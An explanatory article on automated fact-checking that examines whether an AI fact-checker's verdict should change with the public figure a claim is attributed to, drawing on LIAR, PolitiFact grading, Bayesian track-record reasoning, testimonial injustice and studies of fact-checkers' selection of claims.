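# Automated fact-checking of claims attributed to named public figures

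## How an AI fact-checker handles a claim and the name attached to it

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether factual claims are true. In a campaign debate in July 2014, John Kitzhaber, the Democratic governor of Oregon, claimed that Oregon "is the most trade-dependent state in the nation". PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, rated the claim False. Suppose someone gives an AI system this claim twice, attributing it once to Kitzhaber and once to Dennis Richardson, his Republican opponent that year. Most people would say that a claim like this should get the same verdict both times, because Oregon's trade figures are the same whoever is speaking. Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether AI systems behave that way.

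Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs trained on enormous quantities of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Post-training, a further round of training on example conversations and feedback, turns them into assistants that can answer questions such as "Is this true?"

Here, the speaker is the person or body credited with a claim, rightly or wrongly. The attribution is the part of the input that identifies the speaker, such as a politician's name, a party label or a news outlet. The verdict is the final rating.

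### Systems in use in 2026

Many people check claims by asking a chatbot. Staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. They got reliable answers to many of the questions, but some answers were out of date or inconsistent. On the social platform X, users call on bots such as Grok and Perplexity in replies to a post, so the claim they ask about is tied to its author. X also runs Community Notes, corrections that appear under a post once enough raters with differing views approve them. One AI writer produced 52% of the notes that passed this test in June 2026, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Fact-checking organisations use software for parts of their work, though *Show Me the Work* (2025) describes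 significant gaps between the available tools and what fact-checkers need.

### From claim to explanation

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides fact-checking into detecting a claim, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and producing a justification. The claim often needs rewriting before the evidence is retrieved. A chatbot may combine these steps in one reply, or answer from memory without looking anything up, but the division is still useful because the speaker's name can affect every step.

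Researchers often choose "check-worthy" claims, meaning those whose truth the public would want to know. Guo and colleagues point out that this standard is subjective, and they cite evidence that journalists trust stories from male sources more and so see less need to verify them. An alternative is to consider only whether evidence is readily available, which rules out "I woke up at 7 am today" no matter who says it.

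Human fact-checkers openly consider the speaker when choosing which claims to check. PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter* explains that its journalists try to check both parties, but more often check the party in power and people who repeatedly make misleading or attention-getting statements. On X, users do much of the choosing, since their requests help determine which posts the AI note writers receive. A system could therefore judge every claim it receives by the same standard and still publish far more corrections of one party than of the other. An experiment that swaps names on a fixed list of claims would not detect this effect of selection.

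Claims taken from a speech or a post often make no sense alone, so they need to be restated with their context. "We have 21 million unemployed" could be about any country. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a collection of 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, with missing context added to each claim by annotators. It lists the speaker, publisher, date and place in separate fields, which systems may use when they gather evidence or explain a verdict.

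Some claims can't be judged separately from the name attached to them. In a 2020 presidential debate, Donald Trump said of manufacturing, "I brought back 700,000 jobs", and PolitiFact found an increase of about 450,000 before the pandemic. If the same words were attributed to Joe Biden, "I" would refer to someone with a different record, so a different verdict might well be correct. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026), which tested how a poster's profile affects true/false judgements, avoided this problem by excluding first-person claims.

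**Retrieving evidence.** Retrieval is the search for documents to use as evidence. *Show Me the Work* cites a content analysis that found only 31% of papers that set out to automate fact-checking included any method for finding evidence.

When a system searches for evidence, a name in the query can pull in pages about the person instead of pages about the facts. A name can also affect the search less directly. HerO, an open system that came second in a 2024 fact-checking competition, first has a language model write an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim, then looks for real documents that resemble it. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) gave an adapted version the claim that Sean Connery had refused, in a letter to Steve Jobs, to appear in an Apple commercial. When told to support the claim, the model cited a 2008 biography of Jobs by Walter Isaacson, though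 Isaacson's biography came out in 2011. So whatever a model associates with a name, right or wrong, can steer the search before the system retrieves any real documents. Bakke and Heggelund varied the slant of the imaginary article but not the speaker. About half of the retrieved documents changed, while the verdicts stayed fairly stable.

Other claims require a checker to know who made them. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discuss the claim that COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks. Hardly anyone has published a refutation of the claim as worded. The checker can find evidence only after learning the reasoning behind it, which is that making the vaccines requires a chemical extracted from sharks. The checker finds that reasoning by looking into the person who made the claim.

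The documents an AI fact-checker uses also have names attached. Renée DiResta, a researcher of online rumours, built an AI note writer for the 2026 midterms and found that state and local government websites frequently block bots (DiResta, 2026, *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*). Her system therefore has to rely on journalists, fact-checkers and aggregators for facts that an election official may already have published. The model then receives a news outlet's account, under the outlet's name.

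The name attached to a claim can most directly influence an AI fact-checker when it gives its verdict. AlDahoul and Zaki used a simple prompt to ask a fact-checking assistant whether a social-media post was true. The prompt contains four worked examples, an optional description of the account that posted the claim, the post itself (for instance, "Connecticut's take on slot machines is 25 cents on the dollar", which PolitiFact rated false), and the words "Is the claim true or false? Answer:", in that order. The experimenters can change the account description and leave every other word alone.

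With models that expose their probabilities, they did not have to wait for the answer. They read off how likely the model made "True" and "False" as the next word, and computed

p = P(False) / (P(True) + P(False)).

If a model gives "True" a probability of 0.3 and "False" a probability of 0.6, then p is about 0.67 (0.6 / 0.9). This measure is more sensitive than the one-word verdict. A change in the account might move p from 0.67 to 0.64, which would show that the account had some influence even though the verdict stayed "False". However, a reliable shift in p may never change anything a user sees, so an effect on probabilities is a different finding from an effect on verdicts.

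Guo and colleagues treat a claim's source, here the named speaker, as useful extra information when nothing better is available, but hold that it does not ground the claim. Many systems have nothing better. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. Relying on memory alone, the models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 means reproducing PolitiFact's six grades perfectly. These models are older than the ones people use now. A model short of evidence seems likely to rely more on whatever else the prompt contains, including a name, though the test did not examine that.

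Fact-checking systems differ in when they write the explanation for a verdict. *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (2024) distinguishes designs that produce the explanation before the verdict, after it, together with it or independently of it. Some systems now write an entire fact-checking article around a given verdict, as in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026). In these systems, any influence of the name on the verdict occurs before the writing begins, and the article will give reasons for the verdict whether or not the name affected it.

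Guo and colleagues call an explanation faithful when it reflects how the model really reached its answer, and they warn that a generated explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A reply about Kitzhaber's claim might cite only export statistics even if his name affected the answer.

### Did they say it, and is it true?

Someone who asks "Is this claim by Trump true?" may want to know whether Trump said it or whether the claim is correct.

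After Democratic wins in the November 2026 midterms, an image circulated of a post in which Trump supposedly told voters "you are an enemy of the greatest president to ever live". Lead Stories searched Trump's Truth Social account and an archive of his posts and found no such entry (*Fact Check*, 2026). The day before, it had checked an invented statement in which Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, refused to accept his election defeat. In checks like these, the checker has to verify whether the named person made the statement, so changing the name changes the claim, and the original verdict may not hold. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) puts such claims in a separate category, "quote verification".

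A claim can be false even when the named person did make it. In January 2012 Rick Perry, then a Republican presidential candidate, called President Obama a socialist. PolitiFact rated the claim Pants on Fire, its lowest grade. But PolitiFact's entry reads "Says President Barack Obama 'is a socialist'", and adding Perry's name in front produces a true sentence about what Perry says. A model that answers "true" may therefore be judging whether Perry said it, without making a mistake about Obama or favouring Perry. AlDahoul and Zaki removed claims beginning with "Says..." as well as those in the first person. In experiments that keep them, some of the apparent effect of a name may be due only to this ambiguity.

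A verdict that changes when a claim is attributed to someone else is puzzling only if the question is whether the claim is true, and that question is the one that matters for a fact-checker's fairness.

### Verdict scales

*Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) sets out six grades for claims instead of plain true and false, and researchers adapt these grades to their own purposes. The table lists the grades, their labels in LIAR (a widely used dataset of PolitiFact claims), and how AlDahoul and Zaki reduced them to two.

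| PolitiFact grade | Meaning | Label in LIAR | AlDahoul and Zaki |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing | true | true |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information | mostly-true | true |
| Half True | Partly accurate; omits important details or context | half-true | left out |
| Mostly False | Some truth, but ignores critical facts | barely-true | left out |
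| False | Not accurate | false | false |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous | pants-fire | false |

The steps between PolitiFact's grades are uneven. Statements rated False and Pants on Fire are equally inaccurate and differ only in how ridiculous the editors find them. Half True can cover a claim that is vague throughout. It can also cover a claim that joins a true statement to a false one, because PolitiFact gives a compound statement a single grade.

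Researchers sometimes convert truth grades to numbers from 0 to 5, as *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) does. Other datasets don't grade truth. AVeriTeC, for example, sorts claims into supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" for systems that accept their evidence without checking it.

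The choice of scale affects what an experiment on names can find. If changing the speaker moves a claim from Half True to Mostly False, the verdict shifts by one grade on the six-grade scale. If the researcher counts the top three grades as true and the bottom three as false, the same shift becomes a reversal from true to false. If the researcher drops the middle grades, as AlDahoul and Zaki did, the claim is left out of the experiment. Dropping them gives cleaner answers to test against, but it also removes the debatable claims, where a name would probably make the most difference. It is therefore hard to compare how often verdicts change in experiments that use different scales.

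### LIAR

Most of the experiments on speakers and verdicts take their claims from LIAR. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced this dataset, which contains 12,836 short statements from PolitiFact's database. The statements date mainly from 2007 to 2016 and average about 18 words and punctuation marks. Each has one of the six labels. Pants-fire is the rarest, with 1,050 statements, and each of the other five has between 2,063 and 2,638.

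LIAR is useful for this purpose because it includes information about the speaker. For each statement, it records the topic, the speaker's name, party, job and home state, the setting (such as a debate or television advertisement) and a tally of the speaker's ratings. An experimenter can hide, show or replace these details. Republicans account for 5,687 of the statements and Democrats for 4,150. Another 2,185 have no party, and their listed speaker may not be a specific person, as in one entry attributed to "Facebook posts".

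PolitiFact also runs a Flip-O-Meter, which rates whether a politician has been consistent on an issue, not whether the position is right. Wang merged those ratings into LIAR's truth labels, so "full flop" became false, "half flip" became half-true and "no flip" became true. Some of the "false" entries in LIAR therefore record that a politician changed position, and no one could work out the right label for those entries without knowing who the politician was.

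Wang also tested whether information about the speaker helped predict the label. A small neural network that saw only the text chose the correct one of six labels for 27.0% of the test statements, compared with 20.8% for always guessing the most common label. Adding the speaker's name lowered accuracy to 24.8%. Adding all the available details raised it to 27.4%, which Wang considered a significant improvement over text alone, though it amounts to about five more correct answers out of 1,283. Each name was initially an arbitrary code to the network, which had to learn its meaning from some ten thousand training examples, whereas a large language model has already been trained on years of news about the person.

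## When the speaker's identity should affect the verdict

A speaker's identity can properly affect a verdict in three ways. It can settle what the words refer to and help show what the speaker meant. It may also count as evidence, because some people are wrong more often than others. Hardly anyone objects to using identity to interpret a claim, but using it as evidence is controversial.

### Using a name to interpret a claim

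"My administration cut the deficit" is a different claim depending on who says it, as is Trump's "I brought back 700,000 jobs". To check the deficit claim, a fact-checker needs the federal accounts for the speaker's years in office if the speaker is a president, or the state's budget if the speaker is a governor.

Statements that depend on missing context are common. For *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023), three annotators sorted 1,957 PolitiFact statements by whether anyone could judge them as they stood. They marked 927 as possible to judge, 581 as hard and 449 as impossible. One of their examples of a hard statement is "Senator X is against the $15 million cut", because a checker might trace the cut from the senator's name and the amount. "The senator said the earth is flat" is impossible to judge because it could refer to any senator in history. Knowing who made that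 statement wouldn't necessarily help, since the missing name is the senator's. The categories are rough. In an earlier round with only two, the annotators disagreed on 72 of 200 statements.

Once a checker has restated the claim as, say, "The federal deficit fell during Obama's presidency", it no longer matters who said it.

Knowing who made a claim also helps fact-checkers interpret loose wording. PolitiFact tells its journalists to consider the question that prompted a statement and "the point the person was trying to make". When Donald Trump announced his first presidential campaign, he said that "our gross domestic product was below zero" in the last quarter and that this never happens. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces, so it can't be below zero. PolitiFact took him to mean GDP growth, found that it had been negative 42 times in 68 years, and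 rated the claim Pants on Fire.

A checker can easily interpret some speakers more generously than others. Nancy Pelosi, a Democratic leader in Congress, said that under the health care law "everybody will have lower rates". PolitiFact took "everybody" to mean every person and rated the claim False, though a more generous reader might have taken it to mean "people in general". A checker who read "everybody" loosely for one party and strictly for the other would be biased, even if each reading looked reasonable on its own. Facts about the speaker and the occasion should therefore change the interpretation only if they would change it for anyone else in the same position.

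### Using a name as evidence

Suppose two speakers make the same claim. In the past, 30% of speaker A's claims have been true, compared with 70% of speaker B's. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, implies that a checker should start out more inclined to believe B.

For speaker S and evidence E, the rule is

P(true | E, S) = P(E | true, S) × P(true | S) / P(E | S),

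where the vertical bar means "given". The same formula with "false" in place of "true" has the same denominator. Dividing one by the other removes it and leaves the odds form:

P(true | E, S) / P(false | E, S) = [P(true | S) / P(false | S)] × [P(E | true, S) / P(E | false, S)].

The first bracket is the odds that the claim is true before anyone looks at the evidence, here based on the speaker's track record. The second is the strength of the evidence, measured by how many times more likely this evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. This ratio should usually be the same for A and B, but it might differ if the evidence came from the speaker's own office.

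Suppose the evidence favours truth by 4 to 1. A starts with odds of 30 to 70, or 3/7. Multiplying by 4 gives 12/7, a probability of 12/19, or 0.63. B starts with odds of 7/3, which become 28/3, a probability of 28/31, or 0.90.

| Evidence favours truth by | Probability for A | Probability for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (no help either way) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
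| 20 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.996 | 0.02 |

The name matters most when the evidence is weakest. With good evidence it hardly matters, even though A's record is far worse than B's.

The speaker's identity changes verdicts less often than it changes probabilities. If a system answers "true" whenever the probability is above one half, A and B get different verdicts only when the evidence ratio is between 3/7 and 7/3. At a ratio of 4 to 1, their probabilities differ by 27 percentage points, but both verdicts are "true".

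AlDahoul and Zaki found something similar when they tested seven commercial models in October 2026. They described the same poster as having either no fact-check history or two earlier posts rated false. Six of the models rated how likely the claim was to be false on a scale from 0 to 100, and the bad record raised the average rating by 1.3 to 7.0 points. For the seventh, GPT-4o, they measured the probability of "False" directly, and it also rose. Yet the true/false verdicts of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed. These three seem to treat a short bad record as weak evidence, which is reasonable, though the experiment can't show whether they give it the right weight.

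Using speakers' track records has made some automated systems more accurate and others less accurate. In Wang's original tests on LIAR, adding the speaker's record to the text lowered accuracy from 27.0% to 24.1%, and adding the speaker's party instead lowered it to 24.8%. *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (2018) describes a later system, by Kirilin and Strube, that improved accuracy on LIAR by 21% by using a larger collection of speakers' records. That system gave the speaker's record more weight than the statement itself.

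*Automated Fact Checking* (2018) accepts that details about speakers can improve accuracy, but argues that a fact-check has to compare the meaning of the claim with the facts. A high score on LIAR shows that a system can predict PolitiFact's ratings of the claims PolitiFact chose to check. The system could do that partly by learning whose false claims tend to get checked.

### Problems with track records

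Fact-checkers don't pick claims at random. PolitiFact's editor, Bill Adair, said in 2009 that its journalists check things they are curious about, including statements they think are wrong (Smart Politics, a University of Minnesota blog, 2011). *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* gives the example of a politician who makes a few controversial false statements and many uncontroversial true ones. PolitiFact checks the false ones, and the politician ends up with a bad record.

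Fact-checkers' choice of claims can greatly distort a speaker's record. If a politician makes 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true, and fact-checkers examine 50 true ones and 50 false ones, the record shows 50% accuracy. If the evidence on the next claim then favors its being true by 4 to 1, a system that starts from this record gives the claim an 80% probability of being true. Starting from the real rate of 90%, it would give 97%.

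The 50% figure is the right starting point if the next claim is also one that fact-checkers would choose to examine. However, people ask chatbots about all sorts of claims, and there is no reason to expect their choices to match PolitiFact's. Comparisons between speakers are even less reliable. If checkers pick only speaker A's most doubtful claims but a wide range of speaker B's, the two could be equally truthful and still have records of 30% and 70%.

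A speaker's accuracy rate depends on which ratings count as true. LIAR's entry for Mitt Romney, the 2012 Republican presidential nominee, records 19 statements rated Pants on Fire, 32 False, 34 Mostly False, 58 Half True and 33 Mostly True. If Half True counts as true, 91 of the 176 statements were true, or 52%. Only 33 were true, or 19%, if it counts as false. If a fact-checker starts from these rates and finds evidence that is four times as likely if Romney's next claim is true as if it is false, the probability that the claim is true is 0.81 using the first rate and 0.48 using the second. Both rates are likely to be too low, because LIAR's records leave out statements rated fully True.

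Madhyastha (2026), in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, uses these records to model how readers come to believe claims, counting Half True as true. A source with very low credibility moves the reader's starting probability towards 50%, or agnosticism. The calculation for speaker A goes further and treats a claim as probably false merely because A made it. That would be justified only if the record fairly represented what A says, and a fact-checker's archive doesn't fairly represent it.

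A party label is a cruder guide than a personal record because it gives the party's most and least careful members the same starting odds. It also justifies a much smaller change in the verdict. Suppose 45% of one party's claims are true and 55% of the other's. With evidence that favors a claim 4 to 1, the probabilities that it is true are 0.77 and 0.83, a difference of six points. If changing only the party label moved a model's estimate by 20 or 30 points, a gap of this size between the parties' records couldn't justify the shift. If a system already has the speaker's own record, the label would usually add little.

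Wang warns that the counts in LIAR include the statement being checked, so researchers need to subtract it before using them. Otherwise, when a speaker has only one checked statement, the counts reveal its label. A single entry under False means the statement is false, and no entries means it is true.

Even with that correction, using past verdicts to reach new ones can widen the gap between speakers' records. Suppose speaker A has 4 true ratings out of 10 and speaker B has 6 out of 10, perhaps by luck. Each then makes ten claims on which the evidence is evenly balanced. A system that follows the record rates all of A's claims false and all of B's true. A's record becomes 4 out of 20 and B's 16 out of 20. The gap has grown from 20 percentage points to 60, although nobody has learned anything new about either speaker. The system would avoid this if it added to the record only verdicts that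 the checker reached without using the record.

Records also have practical limits. A newly created account has no record, and a politician with a long record on taxes may have almost none on vaccines. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* left out all information about speakers, partly for these reasons and partly because using it raises ethical problems.

### Testimonial injustice

The main moral objection comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007), who argues that a listener commits "testimonial injustice" by giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice. In the central case, the prejudice concerns the speaker's social identity, such as race, class or gender. It harms the speaker as someone who can know things and pass them on, in addition to any practical harm that follows.

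Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a black man in 1930s Alabama, is accused of raping a white woman. The defence shows that the woman's attacker led with his left fist, but Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. The jurors commit an injustice and also reason badly, because evidence this strong should have outweighed almost any starting assumption.

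Fricker doesn't treat every mistaken doubt as an injustice. She imagines a philosopher giving a colleague's opinion on ethics too little weight because a university website lists him under medical sciences, when he is an ethicist. This is an innocent error, and it would still not be testimonial injustice if she had searched carelessly. Fricker also separates incidental cases from systematic ones. Referees at a scientific journal who are prejudiced against a research method may do an author a serious injustice, but unlike the racial prejudice Robinson faced, theirs doesn't follow the author into the rest of life.

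AlDahoul and Zaki apply Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice to AI fact-checkers that rate a claim as less credible because of who makes it. The idea fits ordinary people best. If a system rates posts by line cooks as less credible than the same posts by executives, it adds to the disadvantages that people in low-status jobs already face. Rating a senator's claim as less credible because of a party label may also be an injustice, but usually an incidental one in Fricker's sense, since senators have other ways to be heard.

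However, the idea doesn't fully apply to language models, because Fricker traces the wrong to an ethical fault in the listener, and it isn't clear that a model can have one. The fault might instead lie with the people who trained or deployed the model. One could also set blame aside and object only that the system treats people unfairly.

Ignoring relevant information about a speaker makes verdicts less accurate, and Fricker's account allows for using it. She holds that listeners should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth, and that even stereotypes can sometimes be a proper guide. Giving someone less credibility because of a long, fairly compiled record of false statements isn't prejudice.

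*Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) makes a related case for judging news outlets by reputation. Liao and Cao showed an AI model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screenshots of articles under the names of eight outlets and asked whether each was a credible, trustworthy news source. The model's answers correlated closely with professional ratings of the outlets (0.88), and Liao and Cao consider its trust mostly warranted. It made local errors, such as ranking the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, and it still rated a reputable outlet as trustworthy when the article itself showed warning signs. However, the outlet's name naturally mattered because the question was about the source. The name might matter much less if the model were asked whether a particular claim is true.

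Suppose speakers A and B make equal numbers of claims and the evidence is evenly balanced on all of them. A system that ignores names is right half the time, no better than chance. A system that uses the speakers' records calls everything A says false and everything B says true, and is right 70% of the time. But it also rejects every true claim A makes and endorses every false claim B makes. People who care only about the total number of correct verdicts may accept this, though a speaker in A's position has good reason to call it unfair.

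A fact-checker can also say that there isn't enough evidence. Using the speaker's name helps most in the cases where a careful checker would decline to give a verdict.

### The fact-checkers' rule

The International Fact-Checking Network's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* requires members to apply the same high standards of evidence and judgment to "equivalent claims regardless of who made the claim", and repeats the requirement for weighing the evidence they find. Independent assessors judge applicants against 31 criteria, including these. According to the network's *2026 State of Fact Checkers* (2026), 141 organisations in 71 countries, or 77.5% of signatories, answered its annual survey in February 2026, so the code covers about 180 organisations. PolitiFact likewise says it has no concern about which party a false statement comes from "or who says it".

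Applying Bayes' rule to everyone requires different amounts of evidence from different people, even though a defender of track records might call it a single standard. To reach a probability of 0.9, A's claim needs evidence that favours truth by 21 to 1, while B's needs less than 4 to 1. That seems hard to reconcile with a rule about using the same standards of evidence whoever makes the claim.

The code does allow identity to matter elsewhere. Members must disclose a source's relevant interests where a reader might think those interests affect the accuracy of the evidence. If an oil company supplies figures on pollution, a checker should tell readers who supplied them. Checkers rely on their sources, but they usually don't rely on the speaker, because the point of checking is to avoid having to take the speaker's word for the claim. Members should also try to contact the speaker for supporting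 evidence, but they can still check the original claim if the speaker adds caveats afterwards.

The code binds only its signatories, not AI companies, but an AI fact-checker has a good practical reason to follow the same rule. Readers often already know the speaker's reputation. If the system lowers its estimate because of A's record and the reader then does the same, A's record counts twice. With evidence favoring the claim 4 to 1, the reader ends up at 0.42 instead of 0.63 and thinks a probably true claim is probably false. If the verdict is based only on the evidence, readers can adjust for the speaker themselves.

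Speakers' track records may still help fact-checkers decide which claims to check first. *Automated Fact Checking* suggests that knowing which topics a speaker tends to be truthful about could support a "risk-based approach". The code also limits this use of track records, since members are supposed to select claims mainly by reach and importance.

### Does the name change the claim?

The speaker's name may change what is claimed, or only how much the checker believes it. One way to tell which is to write out the claim in full for each speaker, replacing words such as "I", "my" and "our" with what they refer to, and compare the results.

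"My administration cut the deficit" refers to a different government and different years depending on who says it, so the verdict may differ too. Kitzhaber's claim about Oregon's trade means the same thing whoever makes it, so the verdict should not change with the speaker. The speaker's party can also change what a claim means. "Our party has never voted to cut pensions" is about the Democrats' voting record if a Democrat says it and the Republicans' if a Republican does.

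Vague claims are harder because their meaning can depend on the speaker. "Crime is up" probably refers to one city if a mayor says it and to the whole country if a senator does. Different verdicts could then be correct, as long as the checker states which place and period each verdict covers. If the checker interprets both statements as being about national crime over the same period, there is no reason for the verdicts to differ.

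## The human fact-checks from which models learn

Much of what AI systems learn about judging political claims comes from human fact-checkers. The fact-checkers usually knew who the speaker was when they chose a claim and when they rated it. If the name swayed them at either point, a model can learn the same tendency from their verdicts.

### How fact-checks reach a model

Fact-checks are public web pages, and companies train large language models on huge amounts of web text. A typical PolitiFact page puts a politician's name, a claim and a verdict close together. Learning to predict the next word in such text can therefore teach a model which verdicts tend to go with which names.

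Researchers also use fact-checks as labelled data, training a classifier to reproduce the ratings of thousands of claims. LIAR is the best-known collection, and its 2024 successor contains about 23,000 claims, according to Papers With Code 2's *LIAR2* (2024).

Researchers also treat the same ratings as the correct answers when they measure a system's accuracy. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, for example, scored GPT-4 against LIAR's labels.

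Using the same ratings for training and testing can hide a slant. Suppose a test has 100 claims, and the fact-checkers rated five borderline claims by speaker A false that they would have rated true from speaker B. A model that has learned the same slant scores 100%, while one that applies speaker B's standard to both speakers scores 95%.

A slant in which claims fact-checkers choose to check is even harder to detect, because every label may be correct. The test claims come from the same fact-checkers, so a model scores higher if it has learned whose false claims they tend to check.

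### Who gets checked

*Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) counted how often PolitiFact checked each member of the US Congress in each year from 2018 to 2021. The count included members whom PolitiFact never checked, who were the majority. 20% of members accounted for 90% of the checks, and PolitiFact checked Senator Bernie Sanders more often than all the members from 22 states combined.

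They then estimated the effect of party, controlling for factors including media coverage, years in Congress, Facebook activity and the quality of what members posted. Leaders, a group that included recent presidential candidates, got about two more checks a year than other members. Being a Republican added 0.03 checks a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 fewer checks a year to 0.16 more, and the average member got only 0.38, so a party gap as large as 40% of the average is still possible. The study also leaves out presidents, governors and commentators, and it counts checks without analyzing their ratings.

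PolitiFact has published many verdicts on a few famous people and hardly any on most other politicians. Greene and colleagues warn that a tool trained on this data may do badly with less prominent politicians if they make different kinds of claims.

Politicians' names also appear inside claims. In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checking site, had checked between 2008 and 2023. They searched the wording for the names of 3,703 politicians, so they counted the people mentioned, who often weren't the speakers. False statements had 88.1% higher odds than true ones of mentioning mainly Democrats, and 26.5% lower odds of mentioning mainly Republicans.

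These are changes in odds, which are larger than the corresponding changes in probability. If 10% of true statements mentioned Democrats, 88.1% higher odds would mean that about 17% of false statements did.

Some of the false statements are attacks, such as the claim that John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, rigged polls. Chuai and colleagues say that the asymmetry needn't mean the fact-checkers are biased, since the right may produce more viral falsehoods that need checking. Researchers would probably need a representative sample of all misinformation in circulation to separate the two explanations.

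Whatever the cause, a model could learn that a sentence containing "Pelosi" is probably false, and so rate true claims about her as less likely to be true. An experiment that changed only the speaker's name would not detect this.

### Counting verdicts by party

Conservative critics often count PolitiFact's verdicts by party. In *When ‘Fact-Checkers’ Are Weaponized Partisan Public Relations* (2025), Tim Graham of the Media Research Center, a conservative media watchdog, counted 68 checks of Republicans and 23 of Democrats in the first five months of 2025. PolitiFact gave one of its three lowest grades to 85% of the Republican statements and 39% of the Democratic ones.

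PolitiFact says it checks the party in power more, which in 2025 was the Republicans. But Graham also compared Trump in 2025 with Biden in 2021, both from January 1 to October 22. Trump got one of the three lowest grades in 50 of 54 checks, and Biden got one in 14 of 34.

*Why Us and not Them?* (Andreottola and Louis-Sidois, 2025) found a similar imbalance between January 2009 and January 2013, when a Democrat was president. PolitiFact checked about 2,200 statements by Republicans and 1,200 by Democrats in that period. If Half True is counted as false, 69% of the Republican statements and 56% of the Democratic ones were rated false. The Republicans had a contested presidential primary in those years and the Democrats didn't, which may explain part of the difference in how many statements were checked. Greene and colleagues' finding doesn't contradict these counts, because it covers only members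 of Congress in later years.

The counts show that Republicans have a much worse record on PolitiFact, but not why. Republicans may say more false things, or PolitiFact may choose their weakest claims while choosing more widely among Democrats' claims. It may also rate similar claims differently depending on the party.

Of the explanations for the gap, only unequal rating requires any of PolitiFact's verdicts to be wrong. Graham's percentages mean that PolitiFact graded about 58 of the 68 Republican statements and 9 of the 23 Democratic ones below Half True. For leniency towards Democrats to explain the whole gap, PolitiFact would have to be wrong about roughly 11 of the 14 Democratic statements that it graded Half True or better. Critics could test this by checking those 14 verdicts.

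Graham concedes that some of the checks identify real falsehoods. He also makes a comparison that is more informative than the totals. PolitiFact gave Trump a False rating for calling Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, a communist, but according to Graham it doesn't check Democrats who call Trump a fascist. A large set of such pairs, chosen without knowing how PolitiFact had treated them, would be good evidence of how PolitiFact selects claims to check.

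### Inferring a motive from the counts

Andreottola and Louis-Sidois use game theory to ask what kind of fact-checker would produce this pattern. In their model, two politicians compete for votes on some issue. At least one of them has a true fact to report, and a politician who has none can either admit it or invent a fact. If both report a fact, the fact-checker picks one of the two facts and reveals whether it is true. A politician caught inventing a fact loses the election and also incurs a "shame cost".

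An impartial fact-checker, who wants to catch falsehoods from either party, would check only Republicans if their statements were false more often. Republicans would then be sure of getting caught and would stop inventing facts, so checking them would be pointless. The only stable outcome is for both parties' statements to be equally likely to be false, even if Republicans lack true facts more often. PolitiFact found 69% of one party's statements false and 56% of the other's, so Andreottola and Louis-Sidois conclude that the pattern doesn't fit an impartial fact-checker.

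It does fit a fact-checker with a strong bias towards Democrats, who gains from exposing Republican falsehoods and from confirming Democratic truths. More surprisingly, it also fits one with a mild bias towards Republicans, who likes exposing falsehoods from either party but prefers exposing those from Democrats.

Suppose, for example, that catching a Democrat is worth 1.5 times as much to the fact-checker as catching a Republican. Checking a Democratic statement with a 30% chance of being false is then as attractive as checking a Republican one with a 45% chance. The threat of being checked still makes Republicans invent fewer facts, but only until their rate falls to 1.5 times the Democrats' rate, because below that the fact-checker would switch to checking Democrats. The published verdicts therefore look worse for Republicans even though the fact-checker would rather catch Democrats. This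 explanation works only if Republicans lack true facts more often than Democrats do and the shame cost is low.

The argument assumes that voters abandon politicians who get caught. If they don't, being checked is a weak deterrent, and an impartial fact-checker could keep finding more falsehoods on one side. The main version of the model also reproduces the direction of the pattern but not its size. It assumes that at least one of the two politicians has a true fact, so the two parties' shares of false statements can't add up to more than 100%, but in PolitiFact's ratings they add up to 125%. The model is therefore weak evidence about PolitiFact's motives, but it shows that a fact-checker can give one party a worse record without being biased against it.

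Comparing fact-checkers that cover the same politicians gives firmer evidence about selection, because the politicians' habits are the same for all of them. In *Both Judge and Party?*, Louis-Sidois compared the six main general-interest fact-checkers in France, each of which belongs to a media outlet. They were less likely to check people and organisations that shared their outlet's political leaning.

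### Do fact-checkers agree with each other?

Fact-checkers could choose claims unevenly and still rate each one correctly. One way to test the ratings is to see whether two organisations reach the same verdict on the same claim.

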